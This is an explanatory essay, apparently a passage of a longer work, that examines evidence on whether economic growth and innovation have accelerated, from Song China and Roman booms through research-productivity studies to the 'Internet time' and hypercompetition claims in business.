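Bouscasse and colleagues also note that growth started almost a century before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament against the king. Some historians credit that revolution with starting modern growth by making property safer from the crown. Given these dates, the revolution's political reforms can't have started growth, but they could have helped keep it going.

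### Booms that faded

Growth took off in other places before it did in England. The sociologist Jack Goldstone uses the word "efflorescence" for a period when a society's population, trade and output all rise for several generations and then level off or fall back. A Hoover Institution essay on the English findings uses the same word for the rare exceptions to very slow growth before modern times.

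China under the Song dynasty (960 to 1279) is the example closest to an industrial revolution. Garfinkel cites estimates that China's population doubled between 1000 and 1200, growing about 0.35 percent a year. Europe's population grew by roughly 50 percent between 1500 and 1700, or 0.2 percent a year. Some estimates also put Chinese incomes in 1000 at about the level England reached in 1700, and Chinese iron production around 1000 may have matched that of all Europe in 1700. Garfinkel warns that these numbers are uncertain, but if they are even roughly right, Song China already had most of what England had in 1700.

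China's growth did not continue at that pace. Its population surged again after 1500, but Garfinkel cites estimates that income per person fell by about a quarter between 1600 and 1840 and that industry's share of the economy halved. Farmers were planting maize and potatoes on hillsides where rice wouldn't grow, so the land fed more people without much new technology. Population can therefore be a misleading measure of technology, because a new crop from abroad and a fall in living standards can raise population as much as a wave of inventions.

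The Roman Empire left physical traces of its growth and decline. Archaeologists have dated many more Mediterranean shipwrecks to the two centuries on either side of 1 CE than to the early Middle Ages, which suggests that trade shrank a great deal. Greenland's ice layers contain lead that blew in from European mines and smelters, much of it from refining silver for coins. Lead levels reached their Roman peak in the first and second centuries, dropped around the time of a great plague that began in 165, and stayed low for centuries.

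Neither record measures the whole economy. Divers find wrecks most easily when the cargo was in clay jars, so a switch to wooden barrels would make later trade harder to see. The lead record depends heavily on how much silver the state wanted, and emperors in the third century put less silver in their coins. Trade and mining can also fall without a loss of technology. Shipbuilders may still have known how to build large ships when nobody was ordering them, whereas the Tasmanians may have lost the skills themselves.

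Anton Howes, a historian of the Industrial Revolution who joined Garfinkel's discussion, explains why a boom would normally fade. Each improvement raises output only until everyone who can benefit has adopted it. The first farms to replace ploughs with tractors gain the most, later ones gain less, and eventually no farms are left to convert. Growth from lower tariffs or conquered land also runs out. Another participant suggests that Rome, the Abbasid caliphate and many Chinese dynasties grew because one government had united a large area and opened it to trade, which a state can't keep doing. On Howes's account, growth looks steady only when new improvements arrive before the gains from old ones run out.

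Howes also points out that an improvement affects total output only in proportion to the size of the industry it improves. If manufacturing is a tenth of the economy, doubling its productivity adds about 10 percent to output. Medieval people may therefore have invented more than medieval growth suggests. Part of the later acceleration could have come from inventors working in industries that had become a larger share of the economy.

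### Can feedback explain the timing?

Many of these reversals can count as random shocks in Roodman's equation, because they mostly cancel out in the world total. In Kremer's estimates, world population stayed at about 190 million between 200 and 400, while Rome declined, and fell by only about 5 percent between 1340 and 1400, despite the Black Death. Christiano thinks Roodman's model, starting from the year 1000, leaves the date of the Industrial Revolution uncertain by 500 to 1,000 years, though he hadn't checked the figure. If Europe hadn't industrialized, China might have done so several hundred years later, but a gap of a few centuries hardly matters on that timescale.

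But the equation assumes that each shock is independent of the last, and stagnation in real economies seems to persist. Christiano agrees that a period of stagnation makes another more likely. Roodman's tests also suggest that shocks are related, since output was higher than the equation predicted three times in a row during the nineteenth century. Calling a boom or a standstill random also doesn't explain why it lasted.

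Garfinkel thinks the missing causes include institutions. For much of its history, South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's, although the two began with much the same people, language and culture. The number of potential inventors can't explain that, since both countries could in principle draw on the same ideas from the rest of the world. China contributed very few of the early Industrial Revolution's inventions, although it had about 30 times as many people as Britain at the time.

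Roodman answers that economists count institutions as part of technology, because "technology" in their equations means anything that lets people produce more from the same inputs. More people also form more societies, which try out more laws and customs that others can copy. He may be right about some institutions, but the wider definition makes the theory much harder to test. A king's ban on foreign trade would count as a decline in technology even if everyone still knew how to build ships. Garfinkel doubts that institutions improve mainly because people accumulate better ideas about them.

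Energy seems an even clearer omission. Before people used coal on a large scale, nearly all their power came from plants, which fed workers and draft animals or burned as firewood. Watermills and windmills helped, but nobody could store their power or send it elsewhere. The amount of land limited how much energy each person could use, however many good ideas people had. Coal removed that limit, but it can't have started the acceleration. English productivity had been rising since 1600, and Garfinkel notes that coal made little difference to growth until the nineteenth century.

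The economic historian Robert Allen combines these causes. As Garfinkel summarizes his account, growing trade raised English wages, which made it worthwhile to replace workers with machines, and England had cheap coal to run them. Without both high wages and cheap coal, inventors would have had less reason to build steam engines. Once the engines existed, engineers could improve them and other countries could copy them. In this account, technology helped speed up its own progress, but the feedback became strong only after trade and geography had created the right conditions.

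Christiano objects to explanations that list many differences between farming and industrial societies. He argues that if energy, education, law and finance all affected growth but changed independently, growth should have risen gradually, not in a jump. Garfinkel replies that they changed within the same few centuries and probably reinforced one another, though he finds no existing account of how this happened fully satisfying. If they did reinforce one another, they formed a wider feedback loop than the one between people and ideas.

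Adding natural resources to a feedback model can make growth end in collapse. Roodman added them to the model that had taken off around 1800, letting resources replenish themselves by 0.1 percent a year while production used them up. Takeoff came about a thousand years earlier, because resources had built up while the economy was small. The growing economy then exhausted them, and output fell to zero. Roodman considers this too pessimistic, since people would notice the shortage and respond. Still, feedback produces both the boom and the collapse in this model, without any random shocks.

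## Why has growth not kept speeding up since the mid-twentieth century?

World output is now eight or nine times its 1960 level. If Roodman's growth exponent of 0.55 still applied, the growth rate would have more than tripled since then, but it has roughly halved.

| Period | Average growth of world output (% a year) |
|---|---|
| After the Second World War | about 5 |
| 2000s | 3.4 |
| 2010s | 3.0 |
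| 2020s, with forecasts to 2027 | 2.5 |

The first figure comes from *Economic Growth Through the 2020s*, by the market research firm IBISWorld, and gives poorer countries more weight than the others do, so the comparison is rough. The next two are from the World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects, June 2022*, and the last is from its *Global Economic Prospects* (2025), which calls the 2020s the slowest decade since the 1960s. The decline wasn't smooth, as NIESR's *Will the 2010s be viewed as a period of global growth* finds that growth in the 1980s and 1990s was already about as slow as in most of the 2010s.

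The World Bank forecasts world growth of 2.5 percent for 2026 (Lichtenberg, *World Bank warns the 2020s are becoming a ‘lost decade’*, 2026). The International Monetary Fund, which gives fast-growing poorer countries more weight, expects 3.1 percent (ABC News, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026). A pandemic, two wars and a jump in interest rates account for some of this decade's weakness, so the decade's growth is poor evidence about technology. Population growth has also slowed, from about 2 percent a year in the 1960s to about 1 percent now, which explains about one of the 2.5 percentage points that world growth has lost.

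The richest economies are a better guide to technology, because they can't grow much by copying others. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2002) reports that income per person in the United States grew by 2.20 percent a year in the 1950s and 1960s and by 1.74 percent from 1970 to the mid-1990s. Since 2000 it has grown by about 1.3 percent a year. Growth in American output per hour of work also slowed, from about 2.8 percent a year between 1947 and 1973 to 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019, but has been around 2 percent since.

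### Five times the researchers, the same growth

The United States had fewer than 200,000 scientists and engineers in research and development in 1950 and almost a million by the late 1980s. In leading growth models of the time, including one by the economist Paul Romer, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers. The models therefore implied that growth should have become about five times as fast, rising, for example, from 2 percent a year to 10 percent.

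Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, pointed out that growth had not sped up. He imagined an economist in 1929 who fits a constant growth rate to American income per person since 1880 and uses it to forecast income in 1987. The forecast would have been about 5 percent too high, even though antibiotics, computers, mass higher education and the rise of the industrial laboratory all came in between.

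Growth rates vary a lot from year to year, so Jones couldn't rule out a moderate change. His margin of error for the difference in growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 runs from a fall of 1.69 percentage points to a rise of 1.88. A doubling of growth falls within that range, but a fivefold increase falls far outside it.

Growth in other rich countries doesn't fit the older models either. Between 1950 and 1988, growth in income per person slowed by about 1.8 percentage points per decade in Japan and 1.5 in Germany, largely because both had grown unusually fast while rebuilding after the war. It showed no clear trend in Britain. Because ideas cross borders, American research can speed up growth in France as well as at home. Treating the United States, France, Germany and Japan as one economy allows for this, but it makes no difference, because Jones found that research had expanded quickly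 in all four. The older models could still be right if something else had slowed growth throughout the period by just enough to offset the effect of expanding research, but Jones thought this explanation contrived.

### Why steady growth needs more and more researchers

Jones kept Romer's picture of firms paying people to look for ideas and changed one number. Romer's equation sets φ, the returns to existing knowledge, at exactly 1. Jones let it be lower. Leaving out duplicated work (so λ is 1), his equation gives technology a growth rate of

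g = c·R/A^(1−φ)

Growth can stay constant only if the top and bottom of this fraction grow at the same rate. The top grows as fast as the number of researchers, R. Call that rate n. The bottom grows at (1−φ) times the growth rate of technology. Setting the two equal gives n = (1−φ)·g, or

g = n/(1−φ)

If the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year and φ is 0.5, technology grows by 2 percent a year in the long run. Each year's progress makes the next percentage gain about 1 percent harder, which the 1 percent increase in researchers offsets. If technology grew by 4 percent a year instead, the problems would get harder faster than the number of researchers grew, and growth would drift back towards 2 percent.

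If the number of researchers stays constant (n = 0), growth slows toward zero, though technology never stops improving. Starting from 2 percent a year with φ = 0.5, growth falls to 1 percent after 100 years and to 0.5 percent after 300, when technology is 16 times as good as at the start. If the number of researchers instead fell by 1 percent a year, technology in this example could never become more than four times as good as at the start.

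In the long run, the number of researchers can't grow faster than the population, because eventually everybody would be a researcher. Jones's model therefore ties long-run progress to population, as Kremer's does, but more weakly. A larger population makes technology grow faster in Kremer's model, whereas in Jones's it raises the level of income, and income keeps rising only if the population keeps growing. If a government permanently doubles research spending, growth rises for a while and then returns to n/(1−φ), but income stays higher than it would have been.

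Growth can take a long time to slow to its long-run rate. Jones calculates that growth would take 14 years to fall halfway from 2 percent to a long-run rate of 1 percent if φ is −2, and 203 years if φ is 0.8.

### Growth that can't last

This slow adjustment helps explain how American growth stayed so steady while population growth declined. Jones splits the 2 percent a year by which American income per person has grown since 1950 into its sources:

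| Source | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| A larger share of people doing research | 0.7 |
| More education | 0.5 |
| Less misallocation, such as barriers to women and Black Americans | 0.3 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |

Some sources of twentieth-century growth cannot continue indefinitely. The average American had about 4 years of schooling in 1900 and 13 by the end of the century, but high school and college graduation rates have barely moved since the 1990s. Women's move into paid work could happen only once.

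Jones calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the split between research intensity and population depends on an assumed value for how strongly ideas raise income. Still, the model clearly predicts that growth will slow as education and the share of researchers level off. American growth has been slower since 2000, as he would expect, although the 2008 financial crisis is another obvious reason.

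### Measuring research productivity

To test whether research was yielding less, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. They calculated the effective number by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker, so spending on laboratory equipment counts as extra researchers. If 100 researchers improve a technology by 2 percent a year and 200 researchers later achieve the same 2 percent, research productivity has halved.

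The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from 1971, a pattern called Moore's law. But by the 2010s, keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

They found much the same in farming. American crop yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, but their growth did not speed up, even though research on corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat grew between threefold and more than twentyfold, depending on the crop and what counts as research. In medicine, new drug approvals per effective researcher fell about fivefold from 1970 to 2015. Cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s and less productive afterwards. Each published clinical trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006.

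Across the American economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had declined somewhat. Research productivity had therefore fallen by a factor of about 41, or 5 percent a year. At that rate, the country must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

A yearly figure can mislead because a technology that improves quickly also uses up its easy gains quickly. Jones's exponents account for this. The last column below shows the factor by which a field must multiply its researchers to keep growing at the same rate each time its technology doubles.

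| Technology | φ | Researchers needed after each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 0.8 | 1.15 times as many |
| American economy | about −2 | 8 times as many |
| Corn and soybeans | −5 to −6 | 64 to 128 times as many |

By this measure, chips are the easiest field in the table. Past progress helped chip designers, as the positive φ indicates, but chip density doubled about 20 times, and a 15 percent increase in the workforce with each doubling multiplies it by 16. Bloom and colleagues never found a φ of 1 or more, the level at which a fixed number of researchers could keep growth from slowing.

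The value of φ for the whole economy is far below Kremer's estimate of 0.4. Much of the gap comes from how the two studies count inventors. Kremer assumed their number grows with the population, at about 1 percent a year, whereas Bloom and colleagues found that research effort grew by more than 4 percent a year. If so many extra people produced no extra growth, the difficulty of finding ideas must have risen much faster than Kremer thought.

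If φ had been −2 in Kremer's model of the farming era, with landowners taking a third of output, the growth exponent B would have been zero and population would have grown at a constant rate. Growth in fact sped up, so either past knowledge helped early inventors more than it helps modern ones, or something other than the number of people caused the speedup.

### Objections to the measure

The result depends on the choice of units. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why a constant percentage improvement should be the benchmark. Breeders who add two bushels an acre every year are doing the same work each time, but two bushels is 4 percent of a yield of 50 and only 1 percent of a yield of 200. On the percentage measure, their productivity falls by three-quarters. This is a fair criticism of the phrase "harder to find", but not of the way the percentage measure is used here. Acceleration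 means a rising percentage rate, so the research effort needed for a percentage gain is the right thing to measure. With φ below zero, even the absolute gain per researcher shrinks.

The count of researchers is also doubtful. Jones suspects that official figures miss a lot of inventive work, such as starting a new kind of company. If the missing share was larger in the 1930s, when most inventors worked outside laboratories with a research budget, then research effort has risen by less than 23-fold. But the conclusion would fail only if effort had hardly risen at all. Duplication matters more, because if two teams racing for the same discovery achieve little more than one, some of the fall in productivity comes from crowding rather than harder problems. If useful effort grows with the square root of the number of researchers (λ = 0.5), an 18-fold rise in chip researchers amounts to only about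 a fourfold rise in useful effort, which still leaves a large decline in productivity.

A group of economists defended the older models by supposing that researchers spread out over ever more products. Smartphones, drones and insulin pumps each need their own engineers, so the total can rise while the number working on any one product stays the same. Partly for this reason, Bloom and colleagues studied single products, and they still found research productivity falling. But studying single products introduces a different bias, because a technology that has been worth tracking for 40 years is probably mature, and engineers often make their next big gain by switching to another, as they did when they replaced vacuum tubes with transistors. Figures for the whole economy avoid that problem, though they depend on official productivity statistics.

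Similar results have turned up elsewhere. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, reviews other evidence that each improvement takes more research than the last. Nintil mentions a study by Philipp Böing and Paul Hünermund that extended the method outside the United States, to firms in China and Germany. Growth can still continue. The essay *Draft for comment* argues that ideas have probably been getting harder to find for as long as people have been finding them, and that growth continued because the effort to find them grew too.

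### More to learn before inventing anything

The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the growth model) proposed one reason research gets harder, which he called the burden of knowledge. Newcomers have to learn what is already known before they can add to it. As knowledge grows, they must either study longer or specialize more narrowly, and specialists need partners.

In a 2009 paper he looked for all three signs among American inventors in the last quarter of the twentieth century. Each decade, their age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years, their chance of switching fields between patents fell by about 6 percent, and their average team size grew by 17 percent. In separate work on Nobel laureates and great inventors, he estimated that they became productive at about age 23 at the start of the century and about 31 at the end.

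The signs all fit this explanation, but each has other possible causes. Cheap travel and email make teamwork easier, and young scientists may start late because universities have more doctoral students than jobs. People also find faster ways to learn existing knowledge. A student today learns in one term the calculus that took Newton and Leibniz years to develop.

These effects of the burden of knowledge also look too small to explain the whole decline in research productivity. A fall of 5 percent a year is 40 percent per decade. Teams that are 17 percent larger reduce patents per person by about 15 percent, and starting 0.6 years later takes perhaps 2 percent off a 30-year career. The burden could account for more if narrow specialists also miss combinations that people with broader knowledge would have seen, but patent records don't show whether they do.

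### Have papers and patents become less disruptive?

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk looked for a change in the kind of research people do. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), they analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents with an index based on citations. When later authors cite a paper but not the earlier work it drew on, the paper has apparently replaced that work. This was true of Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA. When they cite the paper together with its sources, it has added to an existing line of research. The index is

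CD = (F − B)/(F + B + S)

The disruption score depends on how many later works cite only the paper in question (F), how many cite both it and its sources (B), and how many cite only the sources (S). The score runs from −1 to 1, with disruptive work near 1. Measured over the five years after publication, the average score fell by more than 90 percent for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by about 80 to 90 percent for patents between 1980 and 2010.

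In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues traced most of that fall to faulty records. If the database lists no sources for a paper, no other paper can be counted as citing them, so B and S are both zero and the paper scores a perfect 1. Many such entries are ordinary papers whose reference lists are missing from the database, which happens more often with old publications. Holst and colleagues found that the plotting software had dropped these perfect scores from a chart in the original paper, which made the problem hard to see.

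The error can be large. Suppose that ordinary papers always average 0 and entries without references score 1. If 30 percent of old entries lack references and only 5 percent of new ones do, the average score falls from 0.3 to 0.05 even though science hasn't changed.

Park, Leahey and Funk replied that a statistically significant decline remains when they leave these entries out, even in their critics' analysis. That may well be right, but with millions of papers even a tiny decline is statistically significant, and missing references account for much of the dramatic fall that made the study famous. Citation habits have also changed, since search engines have led authors to cite more sources than they did when they used card catalogues.

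The original study found that the number of highly disruptive papers per year stayed about the same while the total number of papers grew enormously. This fits Bloom and colleagues' results better than the study's headline finding does. If it still holds after the corrections, science produces major breakthroughs at a steady pace with many more people, which would not mean that scientists have become more timid.

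### Did the loop break around 1960?

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks the acceleration stopped because greater wealth no longer led to a larger population. After the demographic transition, richer families had fewer children, and the extra output went into higher incomes and machines. A tractor can do the work of many farmhands, but unlike them it can't invent a better plough. Alexander dates the break to about 1960, when the world economy's doubling time stopped shrinking.

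Alexander's main graph has the same problem as Kurzweil's countdown. It arranges dates by how many years they came before 2020, so the position of the last few points depends heavily on the choice of 2020. When a reader redrew it counting back from 2050 or 2100, a straight line passed close to nearly all the points. Alexander then pointed to a version by Christiano that plots doubling times against the size of the economy, with no dates on the axis, and shows the same break. Christiano's graph is better, and the break is surely real, given that the growth rate has halved while output has grown eightfold or more.

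The explanation is less convincing than the date. Between 1950 and the late 1980s, the number of American researchers grew by more than 4 percent a year, twice as fast as world population has ever grown. Wealth was producing researchers faster than before, through schools and universities instead of births. If the number of researchers were all that mattered, growth should have sped up after 1960.

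Alexander mentions both the rising share of researchers and the exhaustion of easy discoveries. The second factor brings his account close to Jones's. The old loop could more than offset the growing difficulty of invention because better technology increased the number of inventors without limit, but education can increase that number only until everyone suited to research is doing it.

American income per person has followed much the same growth trend since 1880, so growth in the leading economy had stopped accelerating decades before 1960. World growth kept rising after American growth steadied, partly because Japan, Germany and others were catching up, and partly because death rates had fallen before birth rates did. On this reading, those temporary boosts peaked in 1960.

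Both accounts predict that growth will fade as populations stop growing. Alexander also predicts that growth will speed up again if people find another way to turn money into researchers, and AI is the obvious candidate.

### Inventions that can happen only once

The economist Robert Gordon attributes the slowdown to the difficulty of repeating the gains from earlier inventions. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that a handful of great inventions transformed American life between 1870 and 1970, among them electric light and motors, the internal combustion engine, running water and modern medicine. Some of the resulting improvements could happen only once, such as replacing a household's outdoor toilet with an indoor one. Travel went from the speed of a horse to that of a jet by 1958, and passengers today fly no faster.

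His estimates of total factor productivity, the part of growth that more labour and capital can't explain, rise and then fall.

| Period | Growth of American total factor productivity (% a year) |
|---|---|
| 1890–1920 | 0.5 |
| 1920–1970 | 1.9 |
| 1970–1994 | 0.6 |
| 1994–2004 | 1.0 |
| 2004–2014 | 0.4 |

Computers and the Internet produced the bump after 1994, which lasted ten years. Electricity and engines had kept productivity growing fast for fifty.

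Gordon and Jones agree about most of the facts and expect slow growth, but for different reasons. If Jones is right, a country that doubled its number of researchers would have decades of extra growth, whereas Gordon's view implies that the added researchers would mostly search in vain for inventions as useful as electricity. Gordon's account explains the timing better than Jones's smooth equation, which doesn't show why productivity surged in one half-century and not in the next. But his account is much less useful for predicting what comes next, because nobody can list the inventions that remain. The feedback loop can also run through tools instead of people. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian, argues that scientists keep getting better instruments, from the telescope to the DNA sequencer, which make new discoveries possible.

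Tyler Cowen, another economist, also thinks that Americans have used up their easy gains, but he expects new ones. *Draft for comment* contrasts his view that the slowdown is temporary with Gordon's talk of "the death of innovation, the end of growth". Both would forecast slow growth for next year, but only Cowen would expect it to have picked up by the end of the century.

### Are the gains missing from the statistics?

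Perhaps technology has kept speeding up and economists have failed to count it. Output statistics are based on what people pay, and people pay nothing for Wikipedia, online maps or video calls. When a phone replaces a camera, a map and a shelf of encyclopedias, measured output can fall. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues used surveys and experiments to ask Americans how much money they would want in exchange for giving up online services. Half wanted at least about $48 to go without Facebook for a month, and the typical answer for search engines was more than $17,000 a year.

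These sums are large, but they measure the total value people place on a service, which economists have never included in output for anything else. They don't count what people would pay to keep antibiotics or clean tap water, for example. Uncounted gains can explain a slowdown only if they have grown since the earlier period. American output per hour grew by about 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 and 1.3 percent a year in the decade after, so adding back the missing 1.5 points would only return growth to its earlier rate, and showing acceleration would take more.

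Uncounted gains from digital technology would have to be implausibly large to explain the slowdown in productivity growth after 2004. The economist Chad Syverson calculated in 2017 that without the slowdown, American output would have been roughly $3 trillion a year higher by the middle of the 2010s, far more than most estimates of the value of free digital services. If uncounted digital gains caused the apparent slowdown, it should also have been worst in the countries that make or use the most digital technology. Syverson found that productivity growth slowed in nearly all the rich countries he examined, and by no more in the most digital ones than in the rest.

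## Do firms really run on "Internet time"?

American productivity grew unusually fast between 1995 and 2004, and many managers thought the pace of business had changed for good. In the mid-1990s people in Silicon Valley began to say they worked on "Internet time". They joked that Internet years were like dog years, seven to each ordinary year. Companies leave dated records of their launches and earnings, so researchers can test whether the pace changed more directly than they can for the Stone Age.

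### Netscape and Microsoft

*Competing On Internet Time* (Cusumano and Yoffie, 1998), the best-known study of Internet time, is about Netscape, which made the leading Web browser of the mid-1990s. It draws on more than 50 interviews at Netscape and other companies. Traditional software teams wrote a full specification, built all the parts, and then combined and tested them at the end. Netscape did these steps in parallel. Its programmers started before the specification was complete, and they combined their code into a working product every day. About every six weeks, the team stopped to fix the worst errors and released a test version, at first inside the company and later on the Web for anyone to try. When its 1997 browser was three-quarters finished, Netscape added a new component because it thought Microsoft was planning something similar.

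Technology was speeding up its own progress here in a small way. Netscape's programmers checked each day's build in a browser. Releasing software over the Internet saved the two months or more it took to package and ship disks, though a company can make that saving only once.

Cusumano and Yoffie found that Netscape's methods weren't particularly new. Microsoft had begun working in much the same way in the late 1980s, on ordinary programs such as Excel. The two companies also took about the same time to write similar features. Netscape stood out more for how late it was willing to change its plans than for how quickly its programmers worked.

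Cusumano and Yoffie also had doubts about speed as a strategy. Features that programmers added late got little testing, and the pace strained the testers, the support staff and the customers' patience. Netscape's server teams, which sold to large companies, had to be more careful because too many late changes could make a product unstable, and they spent up to nine months planning some products. Yoffie and Cusumano (1999), in *Building company on Internet time*, credit Netscape's executives with making experience a top priority in hiring, which is not a new idea.

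America Online agreed to buy Netscape in November 1998. Netscape's engineers had decided to rewrite the browser, and version 6 didn't appear until November 2000, more than three years after version 4. By then most people used Internet Explorer, which Microsoft gave away with Windows. Netscape sued Microsoft in January 2002, as MIT Sloan Management Review's *Negotiating Lessons From the Browser Wars* notes, and Microsoft settled the following year for $750 million. America Online stopped supporting the browser in 2008, but by then Netscape's decision to publish its code had led to Firefox.

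Microsoft's own releases slowed down as it won.

| Internet Explorer version | Released | Months since the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 1995 | – |
| 2 | November 1995 | 3 |
| 3 | August 1996 | 9 |
| 4 | September 1997 | 13 |
| 5 | March 1999 | 18 |
| 6 | August 2001 | 29 |
| 7 | October 2006 | 62 |

Computers and programming tools improved throughout those eleven years, yet every gap between versions was longer than the one before. Products tend to take longer to revise as they grow more complicated, but the five-year gap came when Microsoft had almost no competition, and version 7 followed the rise of Firefox. This suggests that competition affected the timing of releases at least as much as technology did. Google later released a new version of Chrome every six weeks, and then every four, but each one changed much less than a new browser version had in the 1990s.

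### Clockspeed and hypercompetition

In *Clockspeed* (1998), Charles Fine, a management professor at MIT, argued that every industry has its own rate of change in products, manufacturing methods and organization. Computer makers replaced their models within months, while aircraft makers kept a design for decades. Fine studied fast industries, as biologists study fruit flies, because many generations pass in a short time.

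However, a difference in speed between industries doesn't show that any of them accelerated. Computer makers may always have changed their products faster than aircraft makers. The economy's average pace could rise because fast industries had grown, even if no industry had sped up.

The business strategist Richard D'Aveni made a stronger claim in 1994. He argued that competition had turned into "hypercompetition", in which short product lives, new technologies and unexpected rivals destroy any advantage soon after a firm gains it. According to *The search for hypercompetition* (Lindskov, Sund and Dreyer, 2020), supporters date the change to between the 1970s and the 1990s. If they are right, products should have shorter lives than they used to, high profits should fade sooner, competitors should enter new markets sooner, and customers should adopt new products faster.

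### Do products have shorter lives?

Bayus (1998) looked for shrinking product lives in desktop computers, where they should be easy to find, by measuring the time from introduction to withdrawal for models introduced between 1974 and 1992. Neither the models nor the technologies behind them had become shorter-lived, and manufacturers had not systematically shortened the lives of products in their lines. Even then, people in the industry took shrinking product lives for granted. The data end before the Web took off, so they can't test Internet time itself.

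INFORMS's *PC Product Lives Getting Shorter?* (1998) reports Bayus's explanation that observers mean different things by "product". A processor design can last for years while the PC models that contain it are replaced. Anyone who compares the life of an old design with that of a recent model will wrongly conclude that product lives have shortened.

A wider range of products can also make change look faster. A company that sells 4 models, each for two years, launches 2 a year. If it expands to 12 models and still sells each for two years, it launches 6 a year. Shoppers and engineers see three times as many new products a year, even though each one stays on the market as long as before.

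Recent products are especially misleading if researchers count only those that have already left the market. Suppose models always last between one and five years. In a study that ends in 1992, every withdrawn model introduced in 1990 will have lasted two years or less, because the longer-lived ones are still on sale. The average life will therefore seem to fall towards the end of any study period, even if models last as long as they did before.

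Customers don't always replace products faster either. Wieser (2017) finds that replacement of durable goods has sped up in some periods and slowed in others. The average car on American roads was about 8 years old in the mid-1990s and is more than 12 years old now, partly because better technology has made cars more reliable, so people replace them less often.

### How long do high profits last?

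A firm with an advantage can earn unusually high profits until its rivals catch up. McNamara, Vaaler and Devers (2003), in *Same As It Ever Was*, tested whether rivals were catching up sooner. They collected about 114,000 yearly results for business units of listed American companies between 1978 and 1997, and estimated how much of a unit's return on its assets carried over from one year to the next. In simplified form, their equation is

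return this year = constant + (0.673 + 0.0001·t) × return last year

where t counts the years from 1979. The full version also allows for inflation, economic growth and a general trend in returns.

High profits were already fading quickly in the late 1970s, long before the Web. About 67 percent of any unusually high return carried over to the next year, so a unit that earned 10 percentage points more than normal would be expected to earn 6.7 points above normal a year later and only about 2 points above after four years.

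The estimate for the number in front of t was slightly positive and too small to distinguish from zero, whereas increasing hypercompetition would have made it negative. Even at the lower end of the usual margin of error, the share carried over would have fallen by only about one percentage point in 18 years. Business units also didn't leave their industries more often over time.

High profits faded faster in the mid-to-late 1980s than before or afterwards. Researchers whose data ended in 1988 could easily have mistaken this temporary change for the start of hypercompetition.

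Wiggins and Ruefli (2005), in *Schumpeter's ghost*, also used data ending in 1997 but reached the opposite conclusion, that advantages had become harder to sustain in a broad range of industries and that firms increasingly stayed ahead through a series of short advantages. Vaaler and McNamara (2010), in *Are Technology-Intensive Industries More Dynamically Competitive?*, explain that this study covered 6,772 companies but concentrated on those that had outperformed their industry for at least ten years in a row, which made up less than 8 percent of the observations. McNamara and colleagues had included good, bad and mediocre performers.

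Vaaler and McNamara then examined 2,309 businesses in 31 industries that spend heavily on research. They found no general trend between 1978 and 1997, and little difference between these industries and others. But the very best performers in research-heavy industries found it harder to stay on top. Both earlier studies may therefore be right, one about firms in general and the other about a small elite. Magazines and management books mostly cover that elite, which would help explain why hypercompetition seemed to be everywhere.

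The period studied matters too. Lindskov and colleagues cite a study by L. G. Thomas and D'Aveni that found that the nature of competition among American manufacturers changed between 1950 and 2002. Part of that change could have happened before 1978, when McNamara and colleagues' data begin.

In their own study, Lindskov and colleagues followed 266 listed Danish firms from 1980 to 2017, which includes the first two decades of the commercial Web. High profits lasted as long at the end of the period as at the beginning, and markets became more volatile only during the 1980s. Firms became slightly less likely to survive, though. A sample of 266 could easily miss a small change, but D'Aveni had described a transformation, which would be harder to miss. Lindskov and colleagues also quote Richard Makadok, who studied American money-market funds and suspected that hypercompetition was "largely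 psychological or perceptual in nature".

These studies are better evidence against hypercompetition than against faster technology, because profits depend on a firm's position relative to its rivals. If every firm in an industry develops products twice as fast, no firm gains on the others, and the leader may stay ahead for as long as before. Google has led Internet search for more than twenty years while constantly changing its technology.

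### Competitors and customers do arrive sooner

The strongest evidence for a speed-up comes from how quickly competitors enter new markets. In 2001 the economists Rajshree Agarwal and Michael Gort published a study of 46 major new products introduced in the United States between 1887 and 1986. They measured how long competitors took to arrive after each product's commercial introduction. The average fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986, halving about every 25 years.

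The sample probably exaggerates the fall, because it consists of products that grew into major markets. A product from 1980 that took 33 years to attract its first competitor would still have had none when the study appeared, so it could not have raised the average. But the decline ran through the whole century, including products that had had decades to attract competitors, so this can't explain all of it.

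Agarwal and Gort attribute the change partly to skilled workers who move between firms and to technical knowledge that spreads more easily. Earlier inventions such as the telephone probably contributed to both, so technology plausibly sped up the copying of later inventions. But faster copying has mixed effects on invention, because other firms can build on a new idea sooner while the inventor has less time to profit from it.

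American households have also adopted new products faster. *New product diffusion acceleration* (2000) covers 31 household electrical products between 1923 and 1996, and estimates how long each took to rise from 10 to 90 percent of its eventual share of households. This took 13.8 years for a product that reached 5 percent of households in 1946, and 6.9 years for one that reached 5 percent in 1980. Adoption therefore sped up by about 2 percent a year.

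Purchasing power, unemployment, changes in the population and the kinds of product involved could explain almost all the differences in speed. Families with more money can buy a new appliance sooner, even if nothing about the appliance has changed. The sample also leaves out products that never caught on, so it can't show whether the typical new product gains customers any faster.

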